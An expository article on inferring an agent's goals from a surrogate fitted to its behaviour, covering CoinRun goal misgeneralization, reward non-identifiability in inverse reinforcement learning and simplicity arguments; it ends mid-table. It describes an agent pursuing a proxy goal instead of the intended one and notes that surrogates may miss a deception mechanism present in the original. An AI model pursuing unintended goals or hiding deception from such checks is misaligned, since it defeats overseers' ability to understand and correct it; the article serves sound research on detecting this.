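# Inferring an agent's objectives from a surrogate model fitted to its behaviour

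## What it means to study an agent through a fitted copy

To infer what an AI system, an animal or a person is trying to achieve, researchers can record what the agent does, train a second model (the surrogate) to reproduce that behaviour, and then examine the surrogate instead of the agent. They train the surrogate using imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, and examine it using either inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, or tools for looking inside trained neural networks. Even a surrogate that matches the record almost perfectly may not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

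### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed as a test of how well agents cope with levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

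In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within the character's reach. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Success rates alone can hide this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only cycled through "right", "jump right" and "down right" got it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate doesn't show that it wanted coins even some of the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought the small difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they found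 it jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

Suppose an observer trains a copy on recordings from the original levels only. Armstrong and colleagues point out that on those levels, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end are the same event. An agent that seeks the coin and one that heads right would therefore leave essentially the same recordings, and a copy of either would learn to run right and dodge. If the observer then moved the coin, the copy's behaviour would come from its own architecture and training, because no recorded step bears on that situation. The copy might well turn back for the coin where the original agent ran on. If it ran on too, that would be because the two networks share a bias. A shared bias is plausible for similar networks, but the observer would have to assume it, because nothing in the recordings supports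 it.

A little variety in where the coin appears can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably once they had placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both results concern what the agent learns, but variety helps an observer in a similar way. With a few recordings of the agent in levels where the coin was in the middle, an observer could have told the two goals apart.

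CoinRun is not an isolated case. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents had orderly preferences among the objects. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and features from the first stage still had some influence after the second. Because each training maze contained only one object, the agents had never faced such choices in training, and a log of that training would contain none.

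### Why anyone works from a copy

Langosco and colleagues could settle the matter by moving the coin because they had access to the agent. Many observers don't. A company that runs a commercial AI system may not release its weights, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a network's internal activations are often inaccessible in such deployments. In other cases the system no longer exists and only its logs remain. People and animals have no weights to download. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to understand animal behaviour, and they developed their own theory mainly with human preferences in mind.

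Researchers may also fit a surrogate simply because it takes less computation to run than the original agent. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) studies groups of 17 language-model agents over 100 steps, which takes 1,700 model calls per run, and tests a fitted surrogate as a replacement for those calls.

### States, rewards and copies

Most of this literature describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which Skalse and Abate write as $(S, A, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, in CoinRun roughly everything on the screen, and $A$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $\tau$ give the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function $R$ attaches a number to every transition from one state to the next, and serves as the formal stand-in for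 a goal. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory $\xi$, a sequence of states and actions, whose total worth is the return:

$$R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma\, R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a coin worth 10 counts for about 3.7 when it is a hundred steps away. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high expected return.

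The usual way to build a surrogate is behavioural cloning: supervised learning in which a model predicts the agent's action from the state. It needs only logged trajectories, without any rewards, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the recorded agent need not be any good at its task. Given $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, the version with logarithmic loss picks, from some class of policies $\Pi$,

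$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i).$$

The loss increases by about 0.1 for a recorded action to which the copy gave probability 0.9, and by about 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. Minimising the total loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. The total includes only recorded states, so it does not constrain the copy's behaviour in other states, which is the difficulty in the CoinRun case. When the copy is run, small early mistakes can also lead it into states the agent never visited, where it imitates the agent less accurately.

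Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes from policy back to reward function. To do so it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns its reward function into actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts optimally. A common and more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp \beta Q^\star(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp \beta Q^\star(s,a')}$$

Here $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The agent may take any action but is more likely to take better ones, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Under most behavioural models, several reward functions fit the same policy equally well. Skalse and Abate observe that a reward function that misses the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable when IRL is used only to build a better imitator, but not when the aim is to learn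 those intentions.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's use on language models, where the property is typically linguistic. A linear probe computes $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to decode which squares an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban will step onto and in which directions it will push boxes. Barez and colleagues caution that high probe accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, not that later layers of the network use it.

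### From goal to verdict

These pieces form a chain: goal, behaviour, recorded trajectories, surrogate, detector, verdict. The detector is whatever procedure takes the surrogate and returns an answer about goals, whether by IRL, by a probe or by comparison. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, for example, learn a separate imitation policy from demonstrations of each candidate goal and use these policies to recognise which goal an agent is pursuing. Something can go wrong at every link:

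1. From goal to behaviour: different goals can call for the same actions, and a clumsy or misinformed agent can act against its own goal.
2. From behaviour to recorded trajectories: the record covers only the situations the agent happened to meet.
3. From recorded trajectories to surrogate: the copy can be wrong wherever the record is thin.
4. From surrogate to detector: the detector can pick up features that the copying introduced and the agent never had.
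5. From detector to verdict: a detector that chooses from a fixed list of goals will return one of them even when the true goal is missing from the list.

The agent's beliefs complicate the first link. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI could have either of two internal models of the world that agree on everything an observer could see but favour opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. The observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose, even though its goal is the same in both cases.

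The surrogate for the language model in the 17-agent groups failed at the copying stage. It predicted whether an agent would move back, stay or advance from a numerical description of what its peers were doing. For one of the formats in which agents received that information, its predictions were right on symmetric test cases, but replaying real group runs showed that it predicted "stay" in situations where the language model moved. The researchers revised the surrogate, froze it and checked it against 44 new runs. They could do this only because they could still call the original language model.

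Even with a suitable list of goals, the inferred goal can be unreliable. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four models that infer an agent's goal from part of its path. For agents not seen in training, the best model identified the right goal 12% of the time when given the first tenth of the path and 60% when given the first nine tenths.

### Three questions about goals

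People often conflate three questions that a detector's result might answer: which reward function the behaviour fits, whether the system has a goal at all, and what computation inside it produces the behaviour.

IRL addresses the question of fit. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the answer the behavioural objective, which is the objective that perfect IRL would recover. It is an "as if" description. Bellot and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. The description helps to predict what the bear will do, whatever goes on in its head. For the CoinRun agent, the corresponding description is "move right". A behavioural copy can help more with the question of fit than with the other two questions, at least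 for the situations in the record.

A good fit does not establish that a system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since one can always construct a reward function that rewards only what the thing does. Testing whether a system pursues any goal requires a rival explanation that involves no goals. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a trajectory is under a mixture of reward-seeking agents with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies, which they call devices. In a small gridworld, a policy that found its target wherever it lay and one that went to where the target used to be both had a 0.9999 probability of being agents. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.07. The test distinguishes goal-seeking from memorised behaviour but does not show whether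 the goal is the intended one.

The question about computation concerns internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it internally searches through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective, and two systems with identical behaviour can differ in this. In the CoinRun agent, one part of the network suggested a different objective from the agent's behaviour. The network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward to come and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. A detector would have returned "reach the wall" if applied to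 the critic and "go right" if applied to the moves.

An observer would never have learned of the critic's preference from logs of the moves, because behavioural cloning copies what the actor did and the critic leaves no separate trace in the logs. Barez and colleagues call this general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. A stand-in can reproduce a network's outputs with a different algorithm, so it may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a stand-in, the original may still have one. Barez and colleagues mostly have in mind stand-ins fitted to the original's activations. A surrogate fitted only to actions is even less constrained to match the original's inner workings.

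## Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Even if the surrogate reproduces the agent's policy exactly in every state, an observer can't determine the agent's reward function from it, because many different reward functions lead to the same policy. This is true even when the observer knows the dynamics, the discount and the agent's planner, which is the process that turns its reward function into a policy. In practice nobody knows the planner exactly, which makes the problem harder. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent that moves from A to B may do so because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

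*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows, for several kinds of agent, exactly which reward functions an observer could never tell apart, even with unlimited data.

### Copying keeps the ambiguity

Their main tool is the invariance partition. Let $f$ be any function that takes a reward function and returns some object, for example the policy of an agent that has that reward function. The invariance partition of $f$ sorts all possible reward functions into groups by the rule

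$$R_1 \sim R_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(R_1) = f(R_2).$$

All reward functions in a group produce the same object. An observer who sees the object can therefore work out which group contains the true reward function, but not which function in the group it is.

Suppose another object $g(R)$ can be computed from the first, so that $g(R) = h(f(R))$ for some procedure $h$. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. The computation can therefore merge groups of reward functions but never split one. Skalse and colleagues state the general proposition that any object derived from another inherits all its ambiguities.

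When an observer uses a surrogate, $f(R)$ is the original agent's policy and $h$ consists of all the later steps: recording trajectories, training the clone and running the detector. Two reward functions that give the agent the same policy also give the same distribution of logs, and therefore of clones and detector outputs. More data, a larger network or a better detector won't distinguish them. A detector may still return one of them, but that choice must come from the detector's design or from other evidence, because the agent's behaviour is the same under both.

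Quantities that an agent computes before its policy can reveal more about its reward function than the policy does. Skalse and colleagues show that the Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state, leaves fewer candidate reward functions than the policy does. An agent only has to compare the actions available within a state to get a policy, so the policy omits how good the state is overall, which the critic in the CoinRun agent estimated.

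### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. To turn a reward function $R_1$ into an equivalent one, $R_2$, choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states where the task ends). Then increase the reward for every transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by

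$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for the state the agent arrives in, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Since the agent can't affect where it starts, it has no reason to act differently.

Skalse and colleagues add a transformation that they call $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the successor state. It covers any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state:

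$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, we can add 5 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the other without changing the action's expected reward. A transition that never happens doesn't affect the expected reward, so its reward can have any value.

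Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant, $R_2 = c R_1$ with $c > 0$.

Whether these changes leave the policy alone depends on the planner. Skalse and colleagues compare optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents with a third kind, the maximum-causal-entropy agent. It maximises its expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, weighted by a temperature $1/\beta$. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, it therefore allows for its own future randomness. The results for a fixed $\beta$ are:

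| Change to the reward function | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | same policy | same policy | same policy |
| Redistribution over successor states | same policy | same policy | same policy |
| Positive scaling | same policy | policy generally changes | policy generally changes |

For the two noisy planners, shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity in the policy. An optimal agent leaves far more open, because a change to its reward function goes unnoticed as long as the best actions stay best. Formally, $R_2$ is a candidate whenever some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

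$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R_1$. A noisy agent reveals more because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, so the frequencies show how much worse one action is than another. Even this result for optimal agents assumes that the agent sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour.

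The choice frequencies determine the size of the rewards only relative to the noise. If we double every reward and halve $\beta$, the policy stays the same, so an agent with strong preferences and noisy choices can behave identically to one with weaker preferences and less noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes and activities, treats rescaled rewards as equivalent only if the noise changes to match. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

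All this assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, but trajectories give slightly less information. A noisy agent tries every action, so in the long run its trajectories show the policy in every state it can reach, and only the rewards of unreachable transitions become completely unconstrained. An optimal agent may never enter many of the states it could reach. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward function is almost unconstrained in those states, except that it must not make entering them worthwhile.

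### Why a policy leaves the value of each state open

The maximum-causal-entropy case has a short proof, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give for rewards that depend on the state and action, $r(s,a)$. An agent of this kind satisfies three equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s,a]$$

$$V(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q(s,a')\big)$$

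$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of the state, including the bonus for randomness. If we take the logarithm of the last equation and substitute the first, we get

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s,a].$$

The observer knows $\pi$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the dynamics, so $V$ is the only unknown on the right-hand side. The theorem states that the policy puts no constraint on it. Pick any function $v$ of the state, put it in place of $V$, and call the result $r$. With this reward, $v$ satisfies the first two equations: the first gives $Q(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and the second then gives

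$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s)\,e^{\beta v(s)} = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. These equations have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows this by proving that repeatedly applying them brings any two trial solutions closer together. So $v$ really is the agent's value function, and the last equation returns the policy we started from.

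Two candidates with value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ therefore differ by

$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s), \qquad \Phi = v_1 - v_2,$$

which is potential shaping averaged over the successor state. Cao and colleagues also give a way to see this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one value per state.

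Later work by Shehab and colleagues uses a version of this result for fixed-length tasks in which the reward function can change over time, so a value can be chosen freely for each state at every time step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result from finite to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

### A reward function that always fits

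The simplest choice is $v = 0$ in every state. With the temperature at 1, the formula reduces to

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s).$$

The agent's reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which it takes that action. Because $V$ is zero everywhere, the agent chooses by immediate reward alone, so it takes each action with probability $\exp(\log\pi(a \mid s)) = \pi(a \mid s)$.

Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has a reward function that fits it perfectly. This is true whether the policy comes from a planner pursuing a distant target or from a table of random numbers. Because such a fit is always possible, it is no evidence that the agent has a goal, let alone that the fitted reward function describes it.

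Similar reward functions work for the other planners. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the reward for an action can be its log-probability minus that of the most likely action in the same state, with the result divided by $\beta$. The best action in each state then has a reward of zero, so all optimal values are zero and the immediate rewards again produce the right probabilities. For an optimal agent with a single best action in each state, Cao and colleagues note that it is enough to give that action any positive reward and all others zero.

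The log-policy reward also shows how little an unrestricted IRL step adds to behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a standard form of IRL, which looks for the reward function under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable return, entropy bonus included. If the candidates are log-policies, the best achievable total is zero, and a demonstration falls short of it by

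$$-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is the loss that behavioural cloning minimises. The two methods solve the same problem. An observer who clones an agent and then fits an unrestricted reward function to the clone has learned nothing new in the second step.

More elaborate methods can produce the same result. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from those of a policy learning to imitate it. The classifier's score has one part for the reward and another for a shaping potential, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, the whole score equals $\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Extracting a reward function from the score requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent's actions connect the states in a suitable way.

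### Two rooms and a jammed door

As an example of this ambiguity, an agent lives in two rooms, L and R, and can stay where it is or move to the other. The discount is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent moves from L to R with probability 0.9 and stays in R with probability 0.9, so it spends most of its time in R, and an observer might well conclude that it likes R.

The log-policy reward explains this behaviour without assuming that the agent likes R. Moving from L and staying in R each earn $\log 0.9 = -0.105$, while staying in L and moving from R each earn $\log 0.1 = -2.303$. Both rooms have value zero, and the agent prefers to move when it is in L and to stay when it is in R.

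Shaping this reward with $\Phi(L) = 0$ and $\Phi(R) = -10$ subtracts $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from the reward for moving into R, adds $10 - 9 = 1$ for each step the agent stays there, and adds 10 for leaving. The discounted sum of these changes, counted from the step into R, is zero no matter when the agent leaves. If it leaves on the next step, for instance, the sum is $-9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$.

| Reward function | L, move | L, stay | R, stay | R, move |
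|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| With deposit | −9.105 | −2.303 | 0.895 | 7.697 |

With the deposit, L is worth 0 and R is worth 10. In L, the Q-value of moving is $-9.105 + 0.9 \times 10 = -0.105$ and that of staying is $-2.303$. In R, the Q-value of staying is $0.895 + 9 = 9.895$ and that of moving is $7.697$. The gap is 2.197 in each room, and $e^{2.197} = 9$, so the agent is nine times as likely to choose the action with the higher Q-value as the other one, exactly as before. We therefore cannot tell from recordings of the agent in these rooms which of the two reward functions it has.

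Then the door jams, and an agent that tries to move from L stays in L. Both actions now leave the agent in L, so only their immediate rewards matter. With the log-policy reward, trying to move is still better by 2.197, and the agent tries with probability 0.9. With the deposit reward, trying to move is worse by 6.802, because the reward still subtracts the deposit for a room the agent can't enter, and the agent tries with probability of about 0.001.

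These predictions are for an agent that knows about the door and makes a new plan. A clone that sees only which room it is in would keep trying with probability 0.9, because that is what it learned to do in L. Its behaviour would match the log-policy prediction, but the match would not be evidence about the original agent's reward function.

The prediction also depends on whether we attach rewards to actions or to transitions. In the formula of Ng, Harada and Russell, shaping applies to transitions. A failed attempt to move starts and ends in L, so it would incur no deposit, and both reward functions would still predict 0.9. Cao and colleagues point out that this form of shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. In the table, however, the deposit is attached to the action of moving, so the agent incurs it wherever it ends up. In terms of transitions, the table's reward function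 combines shaping with redistribution, because moving never leads from L to L while the door works, and the reward for that transition can therefore take any value. We cannot tell from recordings made with a working door whether the agent would incur the deposit for attempting to move or only for arriving.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function on transitions and any two sets of dynamics, the rewards can be redistributed without changing behaviour under the old dynamics, so that the expected reward under the new dynamics takes any value chosen for each state and action where the dynamics differ. This is possible because two different probability distributions over successor states are linearly independent as vectors, so the rewards can satisfy one equation for the old dynamics and another for the new. The theorem needs rewards that depend on the successor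 state, but the example of the two rooms shows that restricting rewards to states and actions doesn't remove the problem, because the free values remain.

### What econometricians knew earlier

Economists met this problem decades before most machine-learning researchers. They use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions about education, work, retirement and having children, and want to know how people would respond to a change in policy. Cao and colleagues connect this aim to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns in past decisions do not reliably predict the effect of a new policy. To predict that effect, economists need to know the rewards behind the decisions.

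In a dynamic discrete choice model, each option has a reward plus a random shock that only the person choosing can see, and the person chooses the best option. Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for the shocks, this model produces exactly the same choices as the maximum-causal-entropy model. The agent in L stays put one time in ten, and the records would look the same whether it had a private reason on those occasions or was randomising. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that methods can generate the same policy but give different meanings to the reward and the randomness.

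Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, open by noting that models of these processes are "generically not identified", and cite 1994 work by the economist John Rust. In econometrics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine it. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that, given the dynamics and discount, choices leave essentially only a value for each state undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents in 2021.

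An agent's choices don't determine its discount factor either. Abbring and Daljord (2020) trace this result to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar, and note that researchers usually fix the discount factor at some value. The log-policy reward gives every state a value of zero, so it produces the same policy at any discount factor. An agent that cares only about immediate reward can therefore behave exactly like one that plans far ahead.

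The usual remedy is to pick one action in each state, called the anchor, and declare its reward to be zero. For the anchor action $a_s$, the formula for $r(s,a)$ becomes, at temperature 1,

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, a_s] - \log\pi(a_s \mid s).$$

This equation has a single solution for $V$, and the other rewards follow from it. Van der Laan and colleagues cite Rust's 1987 study of bus-engine replacement as a classic example, in which researchers estimate the cost of replacing an engine under a zero-reward normalisation.

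Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, which does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. That is fair for behaviour under the recorded dynamics, but predictions for new dynamics can depend heavily on the anchor. In the two rooms, suppose that staying has zero reward. The equation then gives $V(L) = 23.03$ and $V(R) = 1.05$, so the reward is 21.97 for moving into R and −21.97 for moving out. If moving has zero reward instead, the reward is −1.16 for staying in L and 1.16 for staying in R. Both reward functions reproduce the agent's policy. When the door jams, an agent with zero reward for staying tries to move almost every time, while one with zero reward for moving tries with probability 0.76.

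An anchor is reasonable when there is independent evidence for it. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest, for example, that an outside option may plausibly have no immediate reward. An observer may have no comparable reason to think that doing nothing has zero reward for an unfamiliar AI agent.

Other methods use different rules to choose among the candidates. Shehab and colleagues argue that recovering just any reward function that explains a policy is "not particularly meaningful", and look for one that changes as rarely as possible over time or needs as few features as possible. Some older methods choose the reward function under which the agent's actions outscore the next-best alternative by the widest margin. Each rule produces a definite answer, but relying on that answer requires a reason to believe that the agent's real reward function fits the rule.

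### When the ambiguity does no harm

If all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result for some purpose, the observer can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues compare invariance partitions to find out which purposes allow this. For example, suppose the observer wants to predict what the agent in the two rooms would do if it stopped making mistakes. While the door works, the agent would always move from L and always stay in R under every candidate reward function.

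Van der Laan and colleagues also prove that the difference in value between two policies is the same under every candidate, provided that the dynamics and the discount stay the same. Changing from one candidate to another shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the shift cancels when we subtract. Suppose that the agent starts in R and either stays there for ever or moves to L immediately and stays there. These plans are worth −1.05 and −23.03 with the log-policy reward, and 8.95 and −13.03 with the deposit reward. The difference is 21.97 in both cases.

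The same paper shows that the candidates also agree on how the agent would behave if some of its options disappeared, or if it became more or less erratic. Removing an option is therefore different from changing where it leads, as the jammed door does. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows more generally that some "what if" questions have definite answers even when a model's rewards are not identified. In its models of firms entering and leaving a market and of how farmers use their land, the data determine the answers to some of these questions but not others.

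A detector's claim about an agent's goals may hold for all of the candidate reward functions or only some of them. Whether the agent values being in R more than being in L depends on the candidate. R is worth 10 more than L with the deposit reward, the same as L with the log-policy reward, and about 22 less than L when staying is free. But under all of them, while the door works, staying in R serves the agent better than going back to L for good. To learn whether the agent cares about the room or about the act of moving, an observer would have to see how it responds to a different door.

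## When the agent's competence and beliefs are unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's planner, but in practice nobody knows it exactly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. The more natural explanation is that the student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer can reach it only by assuming something about how students plan.

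### Many planners for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where the planner $p$ is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further recordings of the agent's behaviour could add no information. Every reward function still belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function.

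Suppose that the true pair is $(p, R)$ and that $p$ is rational. At least three other pairs fit the policy equally well:

- **An anti-rational planner with the opposite reward, $(-p, -R)$.** Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so the two minus signs cancel and the policy is the same. This agent dislikes everything the true agent likes, and does as badly as it can by its own standards.
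- **A fixed habit with zero reward, $(p_\pi, 0)$.** The agent wants nothing and always follows $\pi$.
- **A greedy planner with a made-to-measure reward, $(p_g, R_\pi)$.** The agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ pays 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other. This is a close relative of the log-policy reward.

The ambiguity is dangerous for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever a helper does without knowing the agent's reward function, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The agent's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, so the helper can't dismiss this worst case.

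### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

The habit and the greedy planner seem contrived, and the obvious response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. In their argument below, $c$ is the length of a few extra instructions.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. So $K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$, and no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
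2. Anyone who has the policy can write down the habit pair or the greedy pair with a few more instructions. So $K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c$, and likewise for $(p_g, R_\pi)$.
3. Putting these together, $K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + 2c$ for every compatible pair. The habit and greedy pairs are therefore among the simplest there are.
4. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes only two minus signs, and so does turning it back. The two pairs have almost the same complexity.
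5. For a human being, the pair that we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the minimum.

The first four steps amount to a proof for any programming language in which these operations are short, but the fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation, and the policy alone does not supply that information. People also disagree about which choices are biased, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

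The conjecture is less convincing for some artificial agents. The shortest description of a chess program's policy may well be a search procedure plus a reward for winning. The true pair is then about as simple as the policy, and so about as simple as the habit and greedy pairs. Simplicity still gives no reason to choose the true pair over those two, or over the anti-rational pair, which is about as simple as the true pair in every case.

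"A few extra instructions" could matter a lot. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. But the gap depends on the programming language, for example on whether it has a built-in command for finding a maximum but not a minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the true pair could have the shortest code in a contrived language, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. It would be odd to let the choice of language settle what an agent wants.

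Other measures of simplicity don't help either. A penalty on running time wouldn't exclude the habit pair, which runs the policy only once, even if it counted against the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for each available action. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but not a mixture that uses the habit in some states and the greedy planner in others.

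### What more environments cannot separate

Suppose the agent in the two rooms, L and R, now chooses without randomness. Button 1 takes it to the other room and button 2 keeps it where it is. It presses 1 in L and 2 in R, so it goes to R and stays there. Then someone swaps what the two buttons do and tells the agent.

| Explanation | Original wiring, in L | Swapped wiring, in L | Swapped wiring, in R |
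|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes R | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anti-rational, dislikes R | 1 | 2 | 1 |
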